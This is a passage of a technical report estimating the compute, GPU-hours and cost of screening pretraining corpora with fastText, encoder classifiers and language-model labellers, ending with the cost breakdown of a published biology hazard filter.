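Classifiers can share an encoder only if it stays frozen. A developer who fine-tunes it separately for different topics, for example biology and cyberattacks, gets two different networks and has to run both.

### Twenty languages

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, screened text in 20 languages other than English to make the FineWeb2-HQ dataset. They used XLM-RoBERTa base, an encoder that supports 100 languages, and kept its parameters fixed. Like the FineWeb team, they passed only the first 512 tokens of each document through the network, assuming that these represent the whole document.

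The encoder has 279 million parameters, 2.5 times as many as Snowflake's, but uses about the same compute per token. Its 12 layers, the same number and width as Snowflake's, contain 85 million parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the embedding table, for a vocabulary that covers many scripts. Applying the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter to the full 279 million would overstate the compute more than threefold (own calculation).

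The team computed one vector per document and tried two ways of scoring it. One was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. The other compared the vector with those of 8,192 good examples and took the closest match. The comparison needs about 13 million FLOP per document, while the encoder needs about 87 billion for 512 tokens (own calculation). Even the more compute-intensive scoring method therefore adds almost nothing to the total. As with Luxical, a developer who stores the vectors can test new scoring layers with little extra compute.

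Messmer and colleagues say the vectors take a lot of compute and suggest fastText for teams with few resources, but the main text gives no GPU-hours for the pass. The released dataset has about 380 million documents after keeping the top 10%, so the encoder must have scored around 3.8 billion. At the FineWeb rate of 830 documents per second, that takes roughly 1,300 H100 GPU-hours (own calculation, assuming similar page lengths). The small neural network gave the best training data overall when the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selections in five languages and ranked the results on each benchmark metric. Its average rank was 4.35 (lower is better), compared with 7.17 for fastText trained on the same examples and 8.72 for unfiltered data.

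A newer encoder would take less computing time. *mmBERT* (2025) reports that its multilingual encoder is more than twice as fast as earlier ones on texts of mixed length. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and processes texts of that length as fast as the older models process texts of 512 tokens.

### What sets the speed

The number of GPU-hours needed to run the same network over the same corpus can vary widely, depending in large part on how a team feeds text to the GPU.

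A GPU processes documents in batches, and in a simple program every document in a batch must have the same length. The program fills the short ones with padding, meaningless tokens that go through the network like any others. If a batch has four pages of 60, 100, 180 and 512 tokens, the program pads the first three to 512. The GPU then processes 2,048 tokens, of which only 852 are text, so nearly 60% of the work is wasted (own calculation).

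Sorting documents by length before batching removes most of this waste, because each batch then holds documents of similar length. NeMo Curator does this by default. Another method is to drop the padding and join the documents in a batch into one sequence, with markers that stop tokens from attending to other documents. *Boosting Distributed Training Performance of the Unpadded BERT Model* (2022) combined the two, grouping documents by length for the attention step. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) removed the padding before the text entered the network, which made their encoder 10 to 20% faster than it would be with other unpadding methods.

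Batch size matters because a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and a single short document can't use them all. *qrater web base v1.0* (2026), a web-quality classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, processed 16 documents per second when its developer sent them one at a time, and about 90 in batches. A 4-billion-parameter model doing the same job improved only from 8.7 to 15, since a larger network requires more computation per document. The batched runs also used faster software, so batching alone doesn't explain the improvement. NVIDIA's default batch size is 256 documents for the FineWeb-Edu classifier (*fineweb edu*) and 1,024 for the two Nemotron-CC encoder classifiers.

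Longer documents can raise or lower a classifier's throughput. *Avey-B* (2026) timed three encoders on B200s, a newer NVIDIA GPU, with texts from 128 to 96,000 tokens. Throughput rose at first because longer texts made fuller use of the GPU, then levelled off and fell. The fall comes mostly from attention. The FlashAttention software reduces the time spent on attention by avoiding slow reads and writes to the GPU's main memory. In *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025), encoders with FlashAttention classified patents 3.55 times as fast as an older BERT model without it, although part of that gain came from their smaller size.

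Warner and colleagues used these methods to build ModernBERT, an encoder with versions of 149 million and 395 million parameters. It takes up to 8,192 tokens at once, so a hazard screen could use it to process most web pages without splitting them. In two thirds of its layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens, which reduces the compute needed for long texts.

*BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) measured the speed of such encoders at the smaller size, in thousands of tokens per second. On texts of exactly 512 tokens, the original BERT reached 98.1 and ModernBERT 76.2. On texts of varying length, ModernBERT slowed only from 75.1 to 73.7 when the limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens. BigBird, an older encoder for long texts, dropped from 71.5 to 50.1 as fixed-length inputs grew. ModernBERT therefore takes about a third more GPU time per token to process long documents than BERT takes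 to process 512-token windows (own calculation: 98.1 / 73.7), but it processes each passage in context. BERT's figure is also a best case, because texts of identical length need no padding.

These speeds are far below FineWeb's, even after allowing for truncation. The FineWeb pass processed up to 420,000 tokens per second on each GPU (own calculation, 61% of 694,000), more than four times BERT's speed in the clinical comparison. An encoder's throughput in one paper is therefore a poor basis for budgeting a pass on different hardware. Ratios between encoders within one test are safer.

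Numerical precision is the last large factor. Developers usually store an encoder's parameters as 32-bit numbers but can run it with 16-bit ones, which halves the data to move and at least doubles the peak speed on recent GPUs. NVIDIA's model card for *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier*, one of the Nemotron-CC classifiers, shows the network loaded in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.016 apart, so rounding can move a page across a threshold only if its score was already very close (own calculation).

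These measures don't change the size of the network, which sets the minimum amount of arithmetic. NeMo Curator also offers a safety classifier for 13 categories of harmful content, built on the 7-billion-parameter LlamaGuard. It needs about 80 times as many FLOP per token as the FineWeb-Edu encoder (own calculation), and NVIDIA warns that it is significantly slower than the encoder-based classifiers.

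## What does a large language model add to the bill?

Developers use language models for screening in three ways. A large model can label a sample of documents, which the developer then uses to train a classifier that needs less compute. A small model trained on a large model's labels can generate labels for the whole corpus. Or a large model can classify every document itself. For a corpus the size of FineWeb, labelling the sample takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a pass over the whole corpus with a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 × 10²², and a pass with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ (own calculations).

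### Labelling a sample

The prompt that Penedo and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B for each of their 460,000 pages has about 340 words. It describes five criteria, each worth one point, and asks for a justification of up to 100 words followed by the total. The team did not publish the compute for this step, but it can be estimated from the length of the texts. Suppose the prompt takes 450 tokens, the average page 840 and the answer 150:

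460,000 pages × 1,440 tokens ≈ 662 million tokens

2 × 70 billion parameters × 662 million tokens ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The encoder pass over FineWeb took at most 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so labelling with Llama took about 6% as much, or 8% if page lengths follow the exponential distribution assumed earlier (own calculations). Llama uses over 800 times as many FLOP per token as the encoder, but it processed very few tokens.

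The share is probably smaller in GPU-hours, because the encoder pass used its GPUs inefficiently. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), which documents a labelled web corpus from Essential AI, reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size to Llama, labelled 0.62 documents per second on each GPU. Qwen wrote about five times as much text per document as Llama's prompt allows. Even at that speed, 460,000 pages would take 206 GPU-hours, or 3% of the 6,000 hours for the encoder pass (own calculation, ignoring the difference between AMD and Nvidia GPUs).

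Under the same assumptions about length, the two labellers that Su and colleagues used needed about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (Mixtral 8x22B, which has 39 billion active parameters) and about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Nemotron-340B). Their total equals 40 to 55% of the FLOP in the two encoder passes over Nemotron-CC (own calculation, for 4.4 to 5.8 trillion tokens). Labelling therefore adds relatively little compute only if the labeller is of moderate size and the corpus is large. For a tenth of FineWeb, labelling with Llama would have taken about 60% as many FLOP as running the encoder, and in the biology filter of *Deep Ignorance* the one-off work took most of the screening compute.

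Scoring these samples costs little money. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025), a paper on web search, gives Google's May 2025 price for Gemini 2.0 as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Scoring the 460,000 pages at that price would cost about $87 (own calculation). Newer open models are also fast. *PersianAnonymizer* (2026) reports that, on eight H200 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 225,000 short messages in 92 minutes, Qwen3-235B in 36 and gpt-oss-120b in 16. The gpt-oss-120b run used 2.1 GPU-hours (own calculation). Web pages are longer than messages and would take more time, but a developer could still relabel a sample of this size several times while refining the definition of a hazard.

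### Essential-Web: a small model that labels everything

Essential AI had a small language model label an entire web corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Each document has labels in 12 categories, none of which concerns hazards. Three categories give the document's subject at increasing levels of detail, such as science, then mathematics, then algebra, using a public-domain system similar to the Dewey Decimal System. Two describe the kind of thinking and knowledge involved, and two describe the type of web page. The rest cover reasoning depth, educational level, technical correctness, errors in text extraction and missing content.

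The company chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its labeller after measuring how closely candidates' labels agreed with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 0.80, but ran at less than half the speed of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 0.74. The 72-billion version of Qwen scored 0.70 and the 14-billion version about 0.5. Speed also depended on the software. DeepSeek-V3 processed 0.14 documents per GPU-second on the version available when the company labelled its sample, and 0.54 on a later one.

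Qwen labelled 104.6 million documents, over 200 times as many as Llama did for FineWeb. It went through them twice with different prompts, because the company added categories along the way. The company then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents. The result, EAI-Distill-0.5b, labelled the full corpus in about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X, using 512 GPUs for about a week:

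23.6 billion documents / (90,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 73 documents per GPU-second

This derived speed is close to the 70 that *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports from a separate speed test, so the two published figures support each other. It equals about 74,000 tokens per GPU-second, roughly a ninth of the speed of the FineWeb-Edu pass (own calculations). The small Qwen also processed far more of each long page than the 512 tokens the FineWeb-Edu encoder accepts. For documents over 30,000 characters, it processed the beginning, the end and a random piece from the middle, about 7,500 tokens in all. A hazard screen that sampled text this way would still leave parts of books and long reports unscreened.

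Labelling the training data took a lot of compute this time. At Qwen's measured speed of 1.40 documents per GPU-second, labelling the sample once takes about 21,000 GPU-hours. Labelling it twice would take about 42,000 if both prompts took equally long, nearly half of the 90,000 GPU-hours for the main pass. Labelling and the main pass each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, while training the small model took only about 1% as much (own calculations, assuming the labeller processed its shared prompt only once).

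Most of that labelling was unnecessary for training the classifier. In a later test, a model trained on 12 billion tokens matched the labels from GPT-4o and Claude as well as the one trained on 82 billion. Those 12 billion tokens are about 12 million documents, which Qwen could have labelled with both prompts in roughly 5,000 GPU-hours (own calculation).

On random documents, the small model's average agreement score was 0.71, close to its labeller's 0.74. But for errors in text extraction, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A developer who needs one particular label, such as a hazard label, should therefore check that label separately.

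Essential AI tested how well the small model found a rare subject, using pages from 42 mathematics websites. The model's subject label caught 97.6% of those pages while selecting only 0.52% of the corpus. On an earlier sample, a simple fastText classifier had to select 47.9% of the documents to catch a similar proportion (98.5%). The company didn't try to improve that classifier with repeated rounds of training, which might have narrowed the gap.

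Stored labels also make later screens smaller. Hugging Face built FineMath, a mathematics dataset, by running an encoder over 7.1 billion documents. Essential AI ran the same encoder over only the 116 million documents already labelled as mathematics, about a sixtieth as many, and its dataset performed nearly as well. A biology screen could likewise start from documents labelled as biology, provided that those labels also cover hazardous text in unexpected places.

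### Why written labels take longer than scores

Unlike the FineWeb-Edu encoder, EAI-Distill-0.5b generates its labels as text, which adds substantially to GPU time. A GPU can process all the tokens of an input document together, but it has to generate output tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Processing many documents at once lets them share each fetch of the parameters, but the GPU must still fetch each document's own intermediate results.

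The speed tests in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* separate these effects. The full prompt has 2,104 tokens and produces answers averaging 791 tokens. The short answer contains only the label codes and is 51 tokens long. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Model | Prompt | Output | Documents per GPU-second | GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | full | full answer | 1.40 | 4,680,000 |
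| Qwen2.5-32B | none | short answer | 6.30 | 1,040,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | full | full answer | 5.07 | 1,290,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | full | short answer | 50.91 | 129,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | none | short answer | 70.28 | 93,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | none | scoring layer, no text | 189.23 | 35,000 |

Using a model one sixty-fourth the size made labelling only 3.6 times as fast, because the small model still had to write 791 tokens. To shorten the output, Essential AI wrote a program that extracted the codes from the large model's answers, then trained the small model to produce only those codes. This made it ten times as fast. The company also left the prompt out of the training examples, so the small model learned the task without instructions. This made it another 1.4 times as fast, even though the software was already storing and reusing the processed prompt. These changes barely reduced the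 small model's agreement with GPT-4o and Claude.

The final step, which the company tested for speed but didn't use, replaces the written codes with a scoring layer. It would have cut the pass from about 93,000 GPU-hours to 35,000. The difference between those two rows is the time spent writing. Reading an average document of 934 tokens took 5.3 milliseconds of GPU time, and writing 51 tokens took another 8.9, so each written token took about 31 times as long as a token read. At 2 FLOP per parameter, reading a token and writing one take the same amount of arithmetic, so the 51 written tokens account for only 5% of the FLOP (own calculations). A FLOP count therefore greatly understates the GPU time that written labels take.

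Asking a model to reason before it answers increases the compute further. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, Qwen3.5-122B labelled 25,974 comments in 26 GPU-hours with reasoning on and 2.5 with it off. A hazard screen usually needs just one score per document or passage, so a developer who trains a small language model for it has little reason to have the model generate text.

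### Other small models over whole corpora

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes three small models that write 18 labels per document, including a five-level content safety rating. The models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and accept up to 64,000 tokens, so they can read most long documents whole. In one run, the team used 3,936 A100s to label about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours. That is about 10 documents per GPU-second, almost exactly the speed of the 4-billion-parameter model in their tests on one A100. The team has released labels for over 3 billion documents. Labeling that many at the tested speed would take about 81,000 A100-hours (own calculations).

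On an H100, the 4-billion-parameter model labelled 27 documents per second at low precision, with about 1,050 tokens per document. At that rate, labelling 15 trillion tokens would take around 147,000 H100-hours, about 25 times as long as the FineWeb-Edu pass. The 0.6-billion-parameter model would still need about 99,000 (own calculations). Idahl and colleagues attribute most of the running time to reading the documents, since the models read many more tokens than they write. But at the same precision, the smaller model ran only 1.8 times as fast as the larger one, even though it needs less than a sixth of the arithmetic. Writing the labels, which takes about 140 tokens per document, probably explains much of why the speed gain was so small.

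The team used large commercial models as labellers, but the providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. A developer screening for dangerous biology or cyberattacks is likely to have documents blocked more often, and may need an open model or special access. The team also warns that its safety labels don't replace a dedicated moderation system.

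Somewhat larger models use much more GPU time. *CodeGraph* (2026) reports 400,000 GPU-hours on 256 A100s, or about 65 days, to annotate hundreds of millions of source-code files with a Qwen model that has 3 billion active parameters. Even if there were 900 million files, each GPU processed only about 0.6 per second (own calculation), far below the 10 per second that Idahl and colleagues reached on the same type of GPU. The two jobs differ in their texts and outputs, and neither is a hazard screen, but the gap is large enough to show that a model's active parameter count is a poor guide to GPU-hours when the model generates its answer.

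### Judging every document

A large language model could, in principle, skip the distillation and judge the whole corpus. With a 70-billion-parameter judge and 15 trillion tokens, the two rules give:

judging: 2 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

training an 8-billion-parameter model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Screening would take 2.9 times as much compute as training (own calculation). The training figure matches the one that *It's All Training* (2026) cites for Llama 3 8B. If the judge and the trained model each read the same tokens once, screening and training take the same compute when the judge has three times as many parameters as the trained model, which here means 24 billion.

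The estimate for judging leaves out the prompt and the answer. With Llama's FineWeb prompt, the judge would also generate 2.7 trillion tokens of justifications and scores, which would raise the total to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the software reprocessed the prompt for every page, the total would reach 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the training compute (own calculations).

Judging compares even less favourably with training when both are measured in GPU-hours. Training the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 470,000 H100-hours at the 43% utilisation of Li and colleagues' larger run. Judging 18 billion documents at the speed Essential AI measured for Qwen2.5-72B would take about 8 million MI300X-hours, about 17 times as many (own calculations). Much of that time goes to generating the 791-token answers, and a judge that returned only a score would need far less.

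Judging the corpus at the Gemini 2.0 price would cost about $3.4 million, including a 450-token prompt and a 150-token answer for each document. The training run would cost about $940,000 at $2 per H100-hour (own calculations). The Gemini price is from May 2025 and excludes discounts for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. Providers have commonly charged half price for such jobs, but judging would still cost nearly twice as much as training. *DS@GT at LongEval* describes a projected cost of $2,528 as prohibitive for experiments, and that was for reading a search dataset of only about 25 billion tokens (own calculation).

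The same approach is practical on a small collection. In the TikTok study, Llama 3.3 70B checked 277,902 comments in 2.2 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $6.14. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studies unsafe training data for image generators, a 7-billion-parameter safety judge checked all 7.94 million training images in about 370 GPU-hours. The 21 training runs took about 2,581 GPU-hours, so judging the images once used about as much GPU time as three average runs (own calculation). This was practical because all the runs could share the judge's labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same point about text, reporting that annotating its pretraining corpus took about three days on eight H100s and that the annotations can serve models of any size.

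For a web-scale corpus, a developer can instead reserve the large model for documents flagged by a classifier that needs less compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a safety classifier to score about 500 million documents on a scale from 0 to 5 and treated those at level 3 or above as harmful. These held 5.5% of the tokens. A larger model then wrote short moral reflections on the harmful documents and on an equally large sample of harmless ones, but it wasn't used as a second judge to remove documents. If a 70-billion-parameter judge read only 5.5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, it would use about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16% of the compute for training the 8-billion-parameter model (own calculation, excluding the first classifier, prompts and answers).

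## How do the published figures compare on one scale?

At the prices assumed below, screening a trillion tokens costs about $100 with fastText, $800 with a small encoder and $7,500 with a small language model that writes out its labels (own calculations). The compute hours used in these calculations come from Wang and colleagues, Penedo and colleagues, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. Su and colleagues published no hours for Nemotron-CC, so most of its row is empty.

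| Pass | Classifier | Tokens in the corpus | Hardware | Hours reported | Tokens per processor-hour | FLOP per token read | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | vectors of 256 numbers | 15 trillion | 80 CPUs | 1,000 (80,000 CPU-hours) | 190 million | 770 | under 1% | $1,400 |
| FineWeb-Edu | encoder, 0.11 billion parameters | 15 trillion | H100 | 6,000 GPU-hours | 2.5 billion | 170 million | 7% or less | $12,000 |
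| Nemotron-CC | two such encoders, plus fastText | at least 4.4 trillion | GPUs and CPUs | | | 340 million | | |
| Essential-Web | language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 24 trillion | MI300X | 90,000 GPU-hours | 270 million | 1 billion | 5% | $180,000 |

We calculated the last four columns. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour for both the H100 and the MI300X, which is a round planning figure for late 2026, not a quoted market rate. GPU costs scale with this rate, so at $3 the FineWeb-Edu pass costs $18,000. For CPUs, the table uses the $0.018 per CPU-hour from the KenLM test. This was a discounted 2024 price, which makes fastText look less expensive. We calculate that the fastText pass would cost as much as the encoder pass only if a CPU-hour cost $0.15, more than eight times the price used here.

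### Utilisation of the FineWeb-Edu pass

An upper bound on the arithmetic comes from assuming that the encoder read every token and used all of its 110 million parameters each time:

2 × 110 million × 15 trillion = 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the H100's peak rate, 6,000 GPU-hours would have allowed

6,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

The first number is 15% of the second, so utilisation was below 15% (own calculation). Leaving out the 25 million parameters in the embedding table lowers the estimate to 12%, and including attention would raise it by about one percentage point.

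Truncation lowers utilisation further, to 7%, because the encoder processed at most 61% of the text. That share assumes an average of 840 tokens per document, which may be too low for FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues counted tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer, and *FLUX* reports an average of 982 tokens per document for a sample of web text counted with the same tokenizer. At that length, the encoder processed at most 52% of the text and utilisation was about 6%, or closer to 5% if many pages were much shorter than the encoder's limit (own calculations).

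The GPUs may have been busier than this suggests, because the peak of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit arithmetic. If the encoder ran with 32-bit numbers, the achievable peak was at most half as high, and the job reached at least 14% of it.

Li and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter training run had a utilisation of 43%. Relative to training, an encoder pass at 7% utilisation therefore looks about six times as large in GPU-hours as in FLOP (own calculation).

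The classifier's small size explains part of the gap. In tests by Idahl and colleagues on a single H100, a 4-billion-parameter model labelled 22.4 documents per second and a 0.6-billion-parameter model labelled 39.9, so the larger model did about 3.7 times as much arithmetic per second (own calculation). Generating labels as text also lowers utilisation. Essential AI's model, which writes out its labels, reached about 5% of the MI300X's rated peak of roughly 1,300 trillion FLOP per second. A faster variant that the company tested, with a scoring layer in place of written labels, would have reached about 14% (own calculations).

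### Converting between processors

Comparing peak rates, the simplest way to convert GPU-hours from one chip to another, works badly for classification. By the Commission's figures, an H100 has 3.3 times the peak of an A100, but Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model ran only 2.2 times as fast on it (22.4 documents per second against 10.3). Switching the H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles its rated peak, but the model sped up by only 21%. Peak rates describe how fast a chip can multiply, and much of the time in these jobs goes to other things, such as fetching data from memory.

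No team has published the same classifier's speed on both an H100 and an MI300X, but two similar models allow a rough check. Idahl and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model labeled 39.9 documents per second on an H100, reading about 1,860 tokens and writing about 143 for each document. The MI300X speed tests in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* imply that its 0.5-billion-parameter model would label about 28 per second for documents and answers of the same length (own calculation, from 5.7 microseconds per token read and 175 per token written). The MI300X result is lower even though the model is slightly smaller and the chip's rated peak is about a third higher. The models and software differ, so this doesn't prove that the H100 is faster for this task. It does suggest that counting one MI300X-hour as one H100-hour is reasonable, with an error that could easily reach 50% but is unlikely to reach a factor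 of five.

Converting CPU-hours is harder, partly because "CPU" can mean a physical core, one of two threads sharing a core, or a whole chip with dozens of cores. Wang and colleagues describe a single machine with 80 CPUs, so they must mean cores or threads, which could differ by a factor of two. Software makes an even larger difference. *FLUX* timed three filtering pipelines on identical 32-CPU machines, using text from the same Common Crawl snapshot. The DCLM and FineWeb pipelines each took about 300 CPU-hours per terabyte, and the FLUX pipeline took 47. The three don't apply exactly the same rules, but a sixfold difference on the same hardware suggests that CPU-hour figures depend on the implementation as well as the method.

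FLOP doesn't work as a common unit for comparing CPUs with GPUs either. The encoder, which runs on GPUs, needs about 220,000 times as many FLOP per token as fastText, which runs on CPUs, but costs only eight times as much at the prices assumed here (own calculations), so money is the better unit for comparing the two.

### What counts as a token

The 2.5 billion tokens per GPU-hour in the FineWeb-Edu row include tokens beyond the encoder's length limit, which it did not read. It read at most 1.5 billion per GPU-hour. The Essential-Web figure needs a much smaller correction because the model shortened only the longest documents, reading an average of 934 of about 1,017 tokens per document, or 92%. FastText has no length limit and reads everything. Compute estimates for a hazard screen that must read whole documents should therefore use tokens read, which narrows the speed gap between the encoder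 and the small language model from about nine times to between five and six (own calculations).

Differences between tokenizers add a smaller error, because 15 trillion GPT-2 tokens and 15 trillion tokens from another tokenizer are different amounts of text. The encoder also splits the text again with its own tokenizer, and its 512-token limit applies to the resulting tokens. Comparing documents per hour avoids this problem only if the documents have similar lengths.

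Duplicates don't change a classifier's speed, but they greatly increase the total compute. Before the last filters, FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens still included pages repeated across snapshots. When its developers removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained. They chose the larger version because models trained on the smaller one did worse. If the last filters had cut both versions by the same proportion, the encoder would have had to process about 3 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1,200 GPU-hours instead of 6,000 (own calculation). Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens contain only 0.2 trillion distinct ones. They removed near-duplicates from the whole of their own corpus, which left 4.4 trillion tokens.

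Essential AI took an approach in between, removing exact copies across all snapshots but near-duplicates only within each one. These steps cut 248.4 billion documents to 70.5 billion, and language and quality filters then left the 23.6 billion that the model labelled. Running the model before the language and quality filters would have taken about 270,000 GPU-hours (own calculation). A developer who wants to screen text in every language could not use the language filter to avoid that computation.

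### What counts as an hour

A published total may cover the classifier alone or the whole pipeline. *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for sorting Common Crawl by language and quality, took about nine hours on 5,000 CPU cores to process one snapshot, or about 45,000 core-hours. Scoring the text with a language model took 13% of the CPU time, and splitting it into tokens took 33%. The published total for this run could therefore be 45,000 core-hours for the whole pipeline or fewer than 6,000 for the scoring alone (own calculations).

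The stages before and after a filter can also use much more compute than the filter itself. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) estimates 45,810 CPU-hours for filtering 60 web snapshots and 221,230 for removing duplicates. A developer who already removes duplicates should not count that work as part of screening.

Published figures are also hard to compare because there is no common rule for counting failed jobs. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on financial transactions, reports a total of about 2,840 GPU-hours that includes reruns after crashes. Its count of 25.8 billion tokens leaves out crashed jobs that saved no summary, so dividing tokens by GPU-hours understates the models' speed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of models that generate text together, includes failed attempts in one of its totals but excludes the gaps between stages and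 a second GPU that was reserved at the same time. Neither study screened a corpus, but a screening team faces the same choices about what to count.

The reported total for Essential-Web agrees with the company's separate speed test, so it can include little time lost to crashes or idling. No similar test confirms the 6,000 hours for FineWeb-Edu, and Wang and colleagues' 1,000 hours for fastText are probably an estimate.

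### The order that remains

FastText remains the cheapest under any plausible correction. Its true cost may be a few times the table's figure because of the old CPU price or differences in software. But the table also understates the encoder's cost per token, since the encoder skipped at least 39% of the text. Per token processed, the encoder costs about 14 times as much as fastText (own calculation).

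The small language model clearly uses more GPU time than the encoder when it writes its labels. With a scoring layer, its pass would have taken 35,000 GPU-hours, only about twice as much GPU time per token read as the encoder (own calculation). That gap is small enough for the uncertainty in converting between the two GPUs to matter. The FLOP count is then a stronger reason to rank the encoder as needing less compute, since it uses about a sixth as many FLOP per token.

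Prompting a large model for every document costs far more than any pass in the table. At the May 2025 price for Gemini 2.0, it would cost about $230,000 per trillion tokens, 280 times as much as the encoder (own calculation). *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found a similar gap on short texts, where fine-tuned encoders cost $7.03 to $10.90 per million requests and prompted commercial models cost $463 to $2,702. Prompting cost 42 to 384 times as much, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared (own calculation). The encoders in that study cost at least ten times as much per text as the FineWeb-Edu pass, presumably because they answered requests as they arrived instead of in large batches.

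An encoder uses roughly ten times as much compute as fastText, and a small language model that writes labels uses roughly five to ten times as much as an encoder. Prompting a large model uses about thirty times as much as the small language model.

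## What has hazard screening cost in practice?

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest published account of how much compute a hazard screen uses. They estimate that their biology screen used 0.83% of the FLOP needed to train the model. In GPU-hours, the filtering run alone used about 18% as much as training (own calculation, inputs below). The gap between these figures is much wider than differences in utilisation usually produce.

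### The pipeline

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of the DCLM web corpus and contained 409,935,485 documents. The last 50 billion were for a final phase called annealing, and were half web pages and half mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The team wanted a model that lacked the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the public biology test they used to define hazardous text.

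To build the blocklist, the team had Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from the collection behind the test and extract scientific terms that are rare in general text. Llama then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were common in both these papers and ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. Some are very specific, such as "raav2/6", but others are as broad as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses".

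Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage. They made up 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents, or about 43 million in all (own calculation).

The second stage is ModernBERT-large, the 395-million-parameter encoder, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 documents. About 74,000 of these were papers with expert labels. Another 64,000 were papers that a Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in forms very unlike a journal paper. The remaining 60,000 were web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The team split documents longer than ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so the classifier processed every escalated document in full.

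Most of what the blocklist escalates is harmless. Llama judged that 11% of the roughly 75,000 escalated web documents it labelled contained the target knowledge. With a ModernBERT threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, which is also 11% of those escalated (own calculations). The team preferred a much lower threshold of 0.0105, which removes more harmless text but misses less of the target knowledge.

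### Where the FLOP went

O'Brien and colleagues itemise the compute for their most demanding set-up, in which both stages screen the data for both phases of training. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Job | FLOP | Share of screening | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% | 0.42% |
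| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% | 0.02% |
| Screening the pretraining text | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% | 0.22% |
| Screening the annealing text | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% | 0.83% |

(The rows add up to 2.61 × 10²⁰, slightly less than the published total, presumably because of rounding.) Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

The first three rows list one-off compute, which makes up about 70% of the total. Only the compute for the screening passes grows with the corpus, and it was 0.25% of the compute used for training.

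The main text of the paper attributes the whole 0.83% to ModernBERT filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues kept that wording in the 2026 ICLR version. According to their table, training and running ModernBERT account for 0.26% (own calculation). A reader who takes the main text literally would overestimate the compute used for ModernBERT filtering more than threefold, and would also overestimate the compute needed to filter a much larger corpus.

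The team also gives a total for a variant that uses less compute. It removes every pretraining document that the blocklist flags and runs ModernBERT only on the annealing text. This takes 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.61% of training compute. Nearly all of that is one-off work, since the only GPU pass is the small one over the annealing text.

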